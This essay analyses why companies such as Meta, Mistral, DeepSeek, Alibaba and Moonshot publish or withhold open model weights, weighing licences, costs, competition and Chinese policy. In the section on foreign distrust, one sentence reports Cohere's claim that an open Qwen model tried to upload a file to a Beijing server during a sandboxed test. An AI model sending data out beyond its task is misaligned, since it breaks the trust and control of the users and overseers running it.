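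The gain was clearer with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in 2025. A small added component scores all the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones, up to 2,048 in the versions that Zhipu and Moonshot use. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens of training to adapt its own model to this method. Zhipu used 20 billion for the main stage, about 2% as much. Zhipu's adapted model scored higher than the original on two of four long-text tests, lower on one and the same on one. Zhipu says the method cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

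By 2026 designs were passing between developers in several directions. Moonshot tested its attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, in a small open model before using it in K3. Zhipu then put it in GLM-5.3-Flash alongside MLA, sparse attention and another component from DeepSeek V4, as Raschka shows in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. K3 also has a compressed form of experts that Nvidia used in its Nemotron models, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Training methods spread too. The Muon optimizer can make attention scores grow until training becomes unstable. Moonshot published a fix, QK-Clip, with Kimi K2, and *Motif 3* (2026) adopted it.

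Similar designs do not always mean copying. Qwen3 and Llama 4 resemble V3 in many ways, but both kept the older attention method, and mixtures of experts were spreading anyway. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in one family, which is now the most common among large mixture-of-experts models. The evidence of borrowing from DeepSeek is more direct for the models in the table from Kimi K2 onwards, because it comes from the developers' own statements or from the models' files.

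### What a release leaves out

Training data is the largest omission. DeepSeek gave exact settings for V3's training but said little about its 14.8 trillion tokens beyond calling them diverse and high-quality. Zhipu disclosed somewhat more about GLM-5's data. It used one classifier to find good web pages and another, trained partly on Wikipedia, to find useful facts in low-quality ones. It also collected 28% more unique code than before. A competitor can copy the general approach, but without the classifiers or the resulting text, it must redo the work and guess many of the choices.

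Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. An algorithm like GRPO fits in a few lines, but a large team can take months to build the tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the programs that score it. Some of this is becoming public. *Kimi K3*, a third-party inventory, lists six code repositories that Moonshot released with the model, including the sandbox platform for training its agents. A model can act safely in a sandbox, but a follower still has to supply good tasks.

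Failed experiments are the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know how many there were. Developers publish some of them. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a form of attention that needs less computation in its M1 model but returned to ordinary attention for M2, explaining that the earlier form had done badly at reasoning and long conversations. Zhipu reported that limiting every second layer to nearby tokens lowered a small model's score on a long-text test by 30 points, even after further training. Either report could save a competitor an expensive mistake. Sometimes there may be little to disclose. When Raschka asked why Qwen3 had dropped the shared expert, one of its developers replied that it hadn't helped enough, that the team worried about running costs, and that there was no straight answer.

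### How much of the lead is in the hidden part

Models with the same architecture can perform very differently. DeepSeek's V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while R1, which has the same design and pretraining, scored 79.8%. Moonshot also kept one architecture from Kimi K2.5 through K2.7, as SemiAnalysis notes, so any improvement between those models came from training. Mistral Large 3 was about level with DeepSeek V3.1 at release but well behind the reasoning version of V3.2, despite sharing most of V3.2's design. Mistral hadn't yet released a reasoning version of Large 3, which probably explains much of the difference.

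Grok 2.5 also provides a little evidence about closed models. xAI published its weights in 2025, a year after it had been the company's main commercial model. Raschka found a fairly standard architecture with eight large experts, a choice that was old-fashioned by then. But this is one model from one company, and not the strongest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have much better designs that nobody outside has seen, so we don't know how much of their lead comes from architecture.

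I would not put much weight on secret data alone either.

Lambert expected the leading American laboratories to pull further ahead because they can spend much more on research computing and data and learn so much from their users. In February 2026, though, those advantages seemed to give them only "relatively fine margins". Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. Where public data is scarce and answers can't be checked automatically, a developer trying to catch up has to pay for data and build its own tests, and a published architecture doesn't help with that.

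Frontier developers' remaining advantage probably lies more in data, training tasks and computing power for experiments than in designs that followers could copy from a released model. Copied designs help only the few developers that can afford pretraining. A university can learn from DeepSeek's report how to train V3 efficiently, but it would still need about 2.8 million GPU-hours to do it.

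## Why Meta and Mistral released their weights

Meta paid for the whole pretraining run of its largest Llama 3.1 model and then let anyone download the result. Whatever else a company believes about openness, a release like this is a trade. It pays if

cheaper complements + adoption + outside improvements + recruitment + influence on standards > lost model revenue + help to rivals

Nobody can measure most of these terms, but a company that earns its money from other products clearly has less model revenue to lose. Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) put advertising at $46.6 billion of the company's $47.5 billion in quarterly revenue, or 98%. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so free copies of their best models would compete with their main product.

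A company behind the leader also gives up less by releasing its weights, because the leader already has a better model and customers who want the best one aren't buying the follower's anyway. How much the release helps other developers depends on what they could already download. If a company publishes a model that scores 60 on some test, other developers gain two points if the best free model scores 58, but twenty if it scores 40. The same release can therefore help rivals a lot one year and hardly at all the next.

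### Cheaper complements

The programmer Joel Spolsky explained complements in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore wants its complements to sell at the "commodity price", which is what they cost when many competitors offer interchangeable versions. Microsoft, for example, refused to give IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system and sold the same system to every company that cloned the IBM PC. PCs became cheap, more people bought them, and each one needed an operating system.

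Spolsky thought this explained most of large companies' spending on open-source software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and free software left its clients with more to spend on consultants. His counterexample was Sun, which sold computers. It made sense for Sun to pay for free software, but Sun also created Java, which let programs run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay, describes the pattern as dominating one layer of a technology while encouraging so much competition in a neighbouring layer that nobody can monopolise that layer.

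Language models are a complement of Facebook and Instagram only in a loose sense, since users pay for neither. But cheap AI helps people make more posts and videos, which gives Meta more places to put ads. It could also help Meta sell messaging services to businesses. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that these services did best where companies could afford to have people answer customers' questions (Rev, 2023). Chatbots would make answering them affordable in more countries.

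Spolsky's account of the browser company Netscape is a closer parallel. Netscape published its browser's source code when Microsoft was already giving its browser away. Spolsky called the release a preemptive move, because a monopoly even in free browsers could have let Microsoft raise the cost of using the web in other ways. He admitted that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing. Meta needs language models for its products and could have faced the same problem if it had depended on OpenAI or Google for them. Zuckerberg made this argument in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, using Apple as his example. He complained that Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want a closed AI provider to have the same power.

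### What Meta expected to gain

On Meta's April 2023 earnings call, between the LLaMA leak and the release of Llama 2, Zuckerberg said that most companies training language models had business models that led them to keep the models closed. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 1Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023) quotes him as saying that, on infrastructure, Meta was "playing a different game" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He cited the precedent of PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for building AI models, which had become the industry standard. Because outside developers work in PyTorch, Meta can adopt their inventions with little extra effort.

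Llama 2 followed in July, with Microsoft as launch partner, and was free for research and most commercial use. Fortune (2024) later called the release a crucial crossroads and the start of a "remarkable comeback" for Meta. In February 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that he expected outside developers to make Llama safer and cheaper to run, the industry to standardise on it, and researchers to prefer working at a company that publishes (*Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He thought Meta would lose little, because turning a model into a product still takes a lot of work and other open models would exist anyway. He said Meta's practice was to publish general infrastructure and keep its products proprietary.

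Lower running costs are probably the most valuable of these benefits. Mark Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that Meta probably devotes much more of its computing to running models, relative to training them, than most AI developers do, because it has so many users. Meta expected capital spending of $66–72 billion in 2025, so if outsiders' work saved 1% of that, Meta would save about $700 million. But Meta doesn't need to own the model that outsiders improve, because a published method for running Qwen faster usually works on Llama too, perhaps after some engineering.

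The argument about standards is weaker. Thousands of programs depend on PyTorch's commands, so switching away from it takes a lot of work. In a spring 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg that software built around DeepSeek's model could easily switch to Llama 4. Zuckerberg replied that models also carry values. French testers had told Meta that an early Llama sounded like an American who had learned French. That may be a good reason for governments to care whose models people use, but it doesn't keep developers on Llama, and many researchers switched to Qwen once they preferred it.

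Openness didn't solve Meta's recruitment problem either. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many joined the laboratory, whose first model turned out to be closed.

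Zuckerberg also argued in his July 2024 letter that releasing a model gives away little when competition is close, because rivals have comparable models or soon will. Meta's release of the largest Llama 3.1 model was the strongest test of this argument, because no free model of comparable strength had existed before. By then Llama had mostly caught up with closed models, according to Fortune.

### The clauses in the Llama licence

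Meta tried to limit the help it gave its biggest competitors. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model, and Meta could refuse for any reason. The limit applied to user counts for June 2023, the month before the release, so companies that passed it later were unaffected. Another clause banned using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

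Fortune (2023) interpreted the first clause as an attempt to lock out rivals such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and found it hard to reconcile with the altruistic tone of the launch. Zuckerberg instead told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta was spending billions on these models, and that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google wanted to sell access to them, Meta should at least get to discuss terms first. The two explanations are compatible. Without the clause, a cloud company could have earned money from Llama without paying Meta. A start-up using Llama was no threat to Meta and might improve the model.

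Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the 700 million limit. Meta had by then relaxed its ban on using Llama to improve other models, and mainly required the names of models trained with Llama to begin with "Llama". Zuckerberg said in the same interview that he would reconsider the licence if it led developers to choose good alternatives over Llama. In August 2026, when developers had many alternatives, Meta released the small Muse Glimmer model under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

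### From Llama 4 to the closed Muse Spark

In January 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", as Willison recorded. Llama 4 came out in April and disappointed almost everyone. Kahn writes that Meta later admitted it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to get some of its benchmark scores, and that the public version did worse.

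Zuckerberg became more cautious in the summer of 2025. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Meta published on 30 July, he wrote that AI beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, thought this might mean fewer open releases. When an analyst asked about the letter on that day's investor call, Zuckerberg answered that his thinking hadn't particularly changed and that Meta had never published everything. He then gave a second reason for caution. Some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so Meta had to ask whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors".

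The second reason fits the trade described above. As a model grows, fewer universities and small companies can run it, so Meta gets fewer outside improvements, while large rivals that can run it still benefit. This reason is less convincing now that hosting companies run very large models for customers. Several were selling access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published it.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, in April 2026 without open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 18 and 13 for the two Llama 4 models at their launch. Only three models scored higher, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. People could use Muse Spark in Meta's products, and a few selected partners could try it through an API. Kahn points out that this made it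 harder for outsiders to use than the closed models Meta's rivals sell. Meta said it hoped to publish future versions.

Neither of Zuckerberg's 2025 reasons explains this decision well. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", so size was not an obvious obstacle. Meta also reported that the model lacked the autonomous abilities to carry out the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios tested. Biological risk is a better explanation. Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous requests on one biology test, but anyone with the weights could have trained it to stop refusing. Meta doesn't seem to have given this reason, though, and The Decoder suggests a commercial motive, that Meta's enormous spending on AI eventually has to pay for itself.

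### The August 2026 essay

Four months later, Meta changed course again and published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory was running.

The essay mainly argues that advanced AI is safest when many people have it. A person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and says it is especially dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others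 discuss.

This argument supports wide access, which isn't quite the same as open weights. Meta could give everyone the superintelligent lawyer through a free app, and most of the essay's promises are about products like this. But Meta would still control the app in a way it wouldn't control published weights. Anyone worried about one company having too much control should therefore want more than free apps, even from Meta.

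Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says that developers copy each other's innovations within months and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had used the same close competition to argue that publishing a model gives away little. He was now writing about America's lead over China, but Chinese developers can download Meta's weights as easily as American ones can. If a two-month lead is that valuable, publishing a new American model on the day it is finished would be a serious mistake.

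He could reconcile the two positions by publishing models late, or only those that rivals can already match. The word "some" allows this. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open after launching a stronger model that it kept closed. The essay also lets Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them, but it doesn't commit Meta to publishing any model that passes.

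Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, gives a less idealistic account of the August announcements, writing that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and that openness might help the company regain momentum, stand out from these rivals and win political support. The essay does advocate policies that would suit Meta, including freer use of training data and of other models' outputs. PPC Land noticed that the essay never mentions advertising, which pays for nearly everything Meta does.

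### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, has no advertising business to pay for its models. It needs customers to buy them, or at least to buy services built on them. Its releases have alternated between free and restricted:

| Date | Model | Who could use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
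| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | Nobody outside, apart from the later leak |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Not released publicly |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Researchers; companies needed a commercial licence |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Not released publicly |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |

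When Mistral released its 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, the company was less than six months old and had no paid product for the model to undercut. The model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Mistral's tests and quickly made the company known to developers. Marketing would have been an expensive way to get that attention, and might not have worked.

Mistral started selling API access in December 2023. It gave away Mixtral but kept its best model, Mistral Medium, for paying customers. In February 2024 it launched the closed Mistral Large and a partnership with Microsoft, which disappointed many people who had thought Mistral was an open-source company. Mistral Large 2 was a compromise that kept some of the benefits of openness and gave up little revenue. Researchers could download and study the weights, but businesses had to pay to run the model on their own machines.

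Mistral returned to permissive licences as competition from free models grew much stronger. It published Mistral Small 3 ten days after DeepSeek released R1, and said it would gradually stop using its research-only licence for general-purpose models. R1 came too late to have caused the release, but Qwen and DeepSeek had already been publishing strong models for months. Businesses had little reason to pay for a Mistral licence when they could download an equally good model for free. When Mistral Large 3 appeared, it was about level with DeepSeek V3.1, so releasing it gave rivals almost nothing new. Mistral could still sell hosting, customisation and support, especially to European companies and governments that want to run a model on their own machines and would rather not use a Chinese one.

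By the end of 2025 Mistral had made its flagship free while still charging for the smaller Mistral Medium 3, so it did not always keep its largest model closed.

### Conviction and self-interest

Zuckerberg may well believe what he writes about concentrated power. Meta published PyTorch and OPT-175B long before Llama was a commercial asset. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the company's votes, so he can act on a conviction that other shareholders don't share. Mistral's founders had also worked on open research before they had anything to sell. Keeping one model closed doesn't prove that earlier support for openness was insincere, because even a sincere supporter has to pay for the next training run.

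For most of 2023 and 2024, Meta had reasons of both conviction and self-interest to release its weights, so its behaviour then is weak evidence of which mattered more. The decisions by Meta and Mistral to withhold weights are better evidence. Going by their public arguments, they would have withheld a model's weights when it became dangerous. But Mistral Medium and Mistral Large were no more dangerous than closed models already on sale, and Mistral withheld their weights just as it began to charge for access, which fits self-interest very well.

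A simple comparison of costs and benefits explains Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed less well. In April 2026 Meta still earned almost all its money from ads and was still behind the leaders, so the comparison would have favoured another open release. Any of three reasons could explain the closure. Muse Spark was better than any model people could download. Since Llama 3.1, Chinese developers had learned a great deal from Llama and become serious competitors. Meta's spending had also grown so much that selling access to models looked more attractive. But such reasons are easy to find afterwards, and the first also applied to Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released.

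The August reversal fits this account a little better. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July, so Meta had less to lose by publishing a strong model of its own. But Wang had already said in April that Meta planned to open future versions, so Kimi K3 can't be the whole explanation.

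## Why Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released their weights

By April 2026, when Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, the strongest models anyone could download came from China. Their developers have little in common. Alibaba sells cloud computing and runs online shops, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are young companies that, like Mistral, depend on their models for income. Their reasons for releasing weights also differ, and only some are documented.

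### How the best open models came to be Chinese

In September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so developers could choose one for a phone or one for a server. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with eight sizes, the largest with 235 billion parameters, all under the Apache 2.0 license.

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, released on 20 January 2025. Few people outside the field had noticed V3 in December 2024. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests and was free to use in an app, which reached the top of Apple's US download chart a week later. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips if strong models were so cheap to train. This was a weak inference, because the widely quoted cost of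 $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and a developer with a cheaper method can also use it to train a bigger model. Nvidia's shares later passed their old high.

R1 may have had a more lasting effect on other Chinese developers. Moonshot had kept its main models closed until it released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind, but Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025. Both companies had just seen a little-known competitor become world-famous by releasing its model's weights, though this doesn't prove that R1 caused either change.

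Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in the same month as Kimi K2, and GLM-5 the following February. Lambert wrote in *Open models recap* that by summer 2026 he was hearing people in San Francisco say they used GLM-5.2 for some of their programming. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August.

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. For the first week and a half people could use it only through Moonshot's own service, which was so overloaded that many users kept getting errors. Florian Brand, Lambert's guest on that podcast, paid for the $200-a-month plan and found K3's code simpler and easier to read than that of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. But when he had Codex check K3's code, it found unusual cases that K3 had missed. Brand also expected further training of K3 to be "super hard", because just loading the weights takes a whole server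 of Nvidia's B300 chips. By September, Cognition was nevertheless selling a model built on K3.

### Liang Wenfeng's explanation

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the most detailed explanation of his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, translated by ChinaTalk as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if rivals could copy its published inventions. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said DeepSeek lost nothing by it. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved away from openness, Liang said DeepSeek would not.

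Liang said this before DeepSeek was famous and while it had no outside investors to impress, so it is good evidence of his motives. His claim that openness cost nothing was also close to true at the time. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the research, and DeepSeek priced its API only slightly above cost. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, had already started a price war. ByteDance cut the price of its flagship model to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. A Chinese developer that published its weights in 2024 was therefore giving up revenue from a product that was already very cheap.

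Liang's argument about temporary moats is weaker. A company with a six-month lead can still make sales during those months, and Liang said in the same interview that copying a technology "requires time and cost". At most, he showed that secrecy doesn't protect a company for long.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, also said that researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work, and that openness attracts people to a company. Recruitment was therefore a stated motive, though probably a secondary one. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity, quotes him as saying that "the solving of the world's hardest problems" is what attracts the best people.

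Two years later Liang had investors, and he gave them a more commercial argument in a four-hour meeting, transcripts of which leaked in July 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcripts, but the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on one, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. In the translation in Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek's strongest model may also be open and that he can't see what ByteDance gains by keeping its models closed. He says openness has no effect on revenue, because other companies find it very hard to run such a large model, and even harder to run it cheaply. He hopes they will try, and is happy to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

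DeepSeek seems to earn substantial revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that most of it comes from businesses. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets businesses run the models on their own machines for free, so those that pay must be buying API access. The Information put DeepSeek's revenue in June 2026 at an annual rate of at least $400 million. The more widely quoted figures from February 2025 are less reliable. DeepSeek published daily revenue of $562,027 and a profit of 545% on its costs, but called these numbers theoretical because they counted free use as paid. Actual revenue was much lower.

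This doesn't rule out an effect of openness on revenue, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would earn if it were the only company selling its models. DeepSeek has also made it easier for others to run its models cheaply. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, according to a headline in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). A company that relied on being the cheapest host would have had good reason to keep that software secret, so Liang's older, cultural explanation fits this release better.

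### Alibaba's cloud business

Alibaba's motive looks much more like Meta's. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* describes Alibaba as keeping Qwen open and then selling customers API access, cloud services and computing power. A free model is a complement of rented computers in Spolsky's strict sense, because anyone who downloads Qwen needs a computer to run it on. The connection between the free model and the company's business is closer than at Meta, whose users never have to buy anything.

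Developers who build on Qwen don't have to rent computing from Alibaba. A developer in Ohio will probably run it on Amazon's cloud, so releasing the weights should bring Alibaba the most cloud business in China and other markets where its cloud is strong. Lambert sees the releases as a way to get developers used to Alibaba. He thinks this has worked extremely well with the small models, but that the largest ones have never compared as well with their competitors.

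This explanation is a strong inference, drawn from outside analysts and the structure of Alibaba's business. Unlike Liang's reasons, it also explains why Alibaba readily released small models but kept its largest ones closed for a long time. Small models bring in developers, and Alibaba can sell large ones directly.

### Customers abroad and scarce chips

Many foreign companies and governments won't send their data to a server in China. Published weights let them run the model on their own hardware or buy access from a local provider. For example, Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud on 29 January 2025, a day before Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data through its own service.

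Chinese developers clearly want foreign users. After visiting most of the leading laboratories, Lambert told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* that they were courting Western audiences and that communications staff sat in on the meetings. It is less clear that foreign distrust was a reason to release the weights. Attention from abroad doesn't fund training, and a customer who uses an American host may pay the Chinese developer nothing. Moonshot has probably partly solved this problem, since Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a commercial arrangement with the American host Fireworks AI.

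Open weights also don't remove all distrust. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). But Cohere had run the model in a sandbox, where it could watch what the model tried to do, whereas a customer of a Chinese API can't inspect the server that way.

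A shortage of chips may be another reason Chinese developers release their weights. If Moonshot has enough chips to serve 100 companies and 300 want Kimi K3, it loses no sales when the other 200 get the model from another host. But some of the first 100 may leave too. American hosts can run K3 on better Nvidia chips, which US export rules keep out of China, and so can offer faster answers.

The chip shortage is well documented. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has about a twentieth of the computing power of its American competitors and wants to buy as many chips as it can at a reasonable price. DeepSeek once set a high price on a model because it feared too much demand, and later cut that price to a quarter. Moonshot's overloaded service in July is further evidence of the shortage. But Liang doesn't mention chips among his reasons for publishing, so the link between the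 shortage and publishing is an inference. The shortage is also a better explanation of why these companies lose little by publishing than of what they gain from it.

### What the government wants

China's leaders have publicly encouraged openness. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this, because Xi called for security and control in the next part of the speech. China's rules on generative AI also commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally.

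Xi's speech also came too late to explain most of the releases. Alibaba and DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, and Moonshot had launched K3 before the speech. DeepSeek's early money came from High-Flyer. When DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in 2026, the state's AI investment fund contributed 1 billion yuan, or about 2%, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", in the translation by The Low Down. ChinaTalk warns against taking the remark literally and suspects he was assuring them that he would manage the money carefully. Official approval makes publishing safer for a Chinese company, but there is little evidence that officials told any of these companies to release their weights.

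The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, partly out of concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. On the same day, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that regulation might soon change because models like GLM-5.2 were nearing the frontier.

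The proposal that followed was fairly mild. On 16 October two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without an export licence. Transferring the underlying technology abroad would require a licence, but open-source releases would receive one automatically. Within a week a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which implies much more official discretion than "registration", the term used in Yicai's report on the same announcement.

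If the process really is automatic, the draft changes little for now. But it would subject open releases to a procedure that doesn't apply to closed APIs, and officials could make that procedure stricter later. Developers worried about this would have a new reason to sell access and keep their weights private.

### Alibaba's Max models and tighter licences

Alibaba's largest models have gone back and forth:

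| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Published |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Published |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Promised for the following week |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Alibaba's promise to publish Qwen3.8-Max was a real change of policy, reported in the state-run Global Times (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). Alibaba had already announced in July that its next big model would be open, as Lambert noted at the time. The announcement came within about a week of Kimi K3's launch and Xi's speech, so either could have prompted it. The policy lasted less than four months. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said smaller Qwen4 models would follow soon (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max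 Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026).

Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost customers abroad, so Alibaba did not use the closure to raise its price. But because nobody else can host the model, every customer has to pay Alibaba. Safety could be another reason for keeping the weights closed. Alibaba removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks, and added training against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Anyone with the weights could undo some of this. However, Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and it still released the model's weights.

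Moonshot tightened its licence instead. K2's licence had only a branding clause, while K3's also requires the larger sellers of model access, which are the companies most able to take Moonshot's API customers, to negotiate with Moonshot first. Most other users still pay nothing, so Moonshot keeps most of the attention that an open release brings, and it can also negotiate for a share of the hosting revenue. Liang says he welcomes such competitors, and DeepSeek's MIT licence lets them sell access to its models without negotiating.

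Brand says MiniMax has also made its licences more restrictive over time, and he connects this with its stock market listing. He wondered whether Xi's speech would reverse the trend. In August MiniMax promised to publish the weights of its next model.

All these companies need more money as models grow. DeepSeek had refused outside investment for nearly three years, but The Information reports that the company changed its mind after being "spooked" by Anthropic's Mythos. Liang told investors that China had too many companies building general models and would end up with three or four serious competitors. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble getting funding before others do, possibly by the end of 2026, and expects the effect on their models to show three to nine months later.

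### Whether openness ends when a company catches up

A simple theory that would explain much of this is that a company publishes its weights when it is behind, because it has little to sell and needs attention, then closes its models and charges for them once it catches up. OpenAI's history roughly fits this theory, and so does what Mistral did in early 2024. If the theory is right, the Chinese developers will also stop releasing their weights once they catch up.

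The events of autumn 2026 don't fit the theory well. Moonshot had the best open-weight model, which beat every closed model on a software test in Amazon's comparison, and it published the weights twelve days after putting the model on sale. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which was not clearly better than Moonshot's model. Alibaba claimed a win over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, but its own charts, as Stan reports them, show Qwen4-Max at 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Moonshot had also switched from closed models to open ones as it got stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

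A company's other routes to customers seem to predict better whether it releases its weights. ByteDance faces the same government, the same chip restrictions and at least as much foreign distrust as the others, yet it has always kept its best models closed, so those three pressures can't be enough to make a company publish. ByteDance already reaches an enormous number of people through its own apps, including the chatbot Doubao, and doesn't need free weights to get noticed. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can sell Qwen4-Max to existing customers. Moonshot and Zhipu had neither advantage, and open weights made them known to developers around the world.

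This explanation has exceptions too. The food-delivery company Meituan publishes its LongCat models, and the phone maker Xiaomi publishes its MiMo models, though neither company depends on selling them. Lambert thinks companies like Meituan probably get a lot of value from using their models internally, in which case they lose little by publishing them. DeepSeek is the hardest case to explain. It published its models when it had almost no revenue and kept doing so after its revenue reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Liang says it releases the same models it serves to its own customers.

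DeepSeek may be able to keep releasing its weights for longer than its finances alone would suggest. Liang supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan in its first funding round himself, so outside investors have less power to make him close the models. He also reportedly paused the next round after the transcript leaked. Moonshot and Zhipu depend much more on outside funding. If they run short of money, a more restrictive licence or a longer delay before publishing would be easier to defend to their developers than closing their models.

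## Releasing a weaker model while keeping the best one closed

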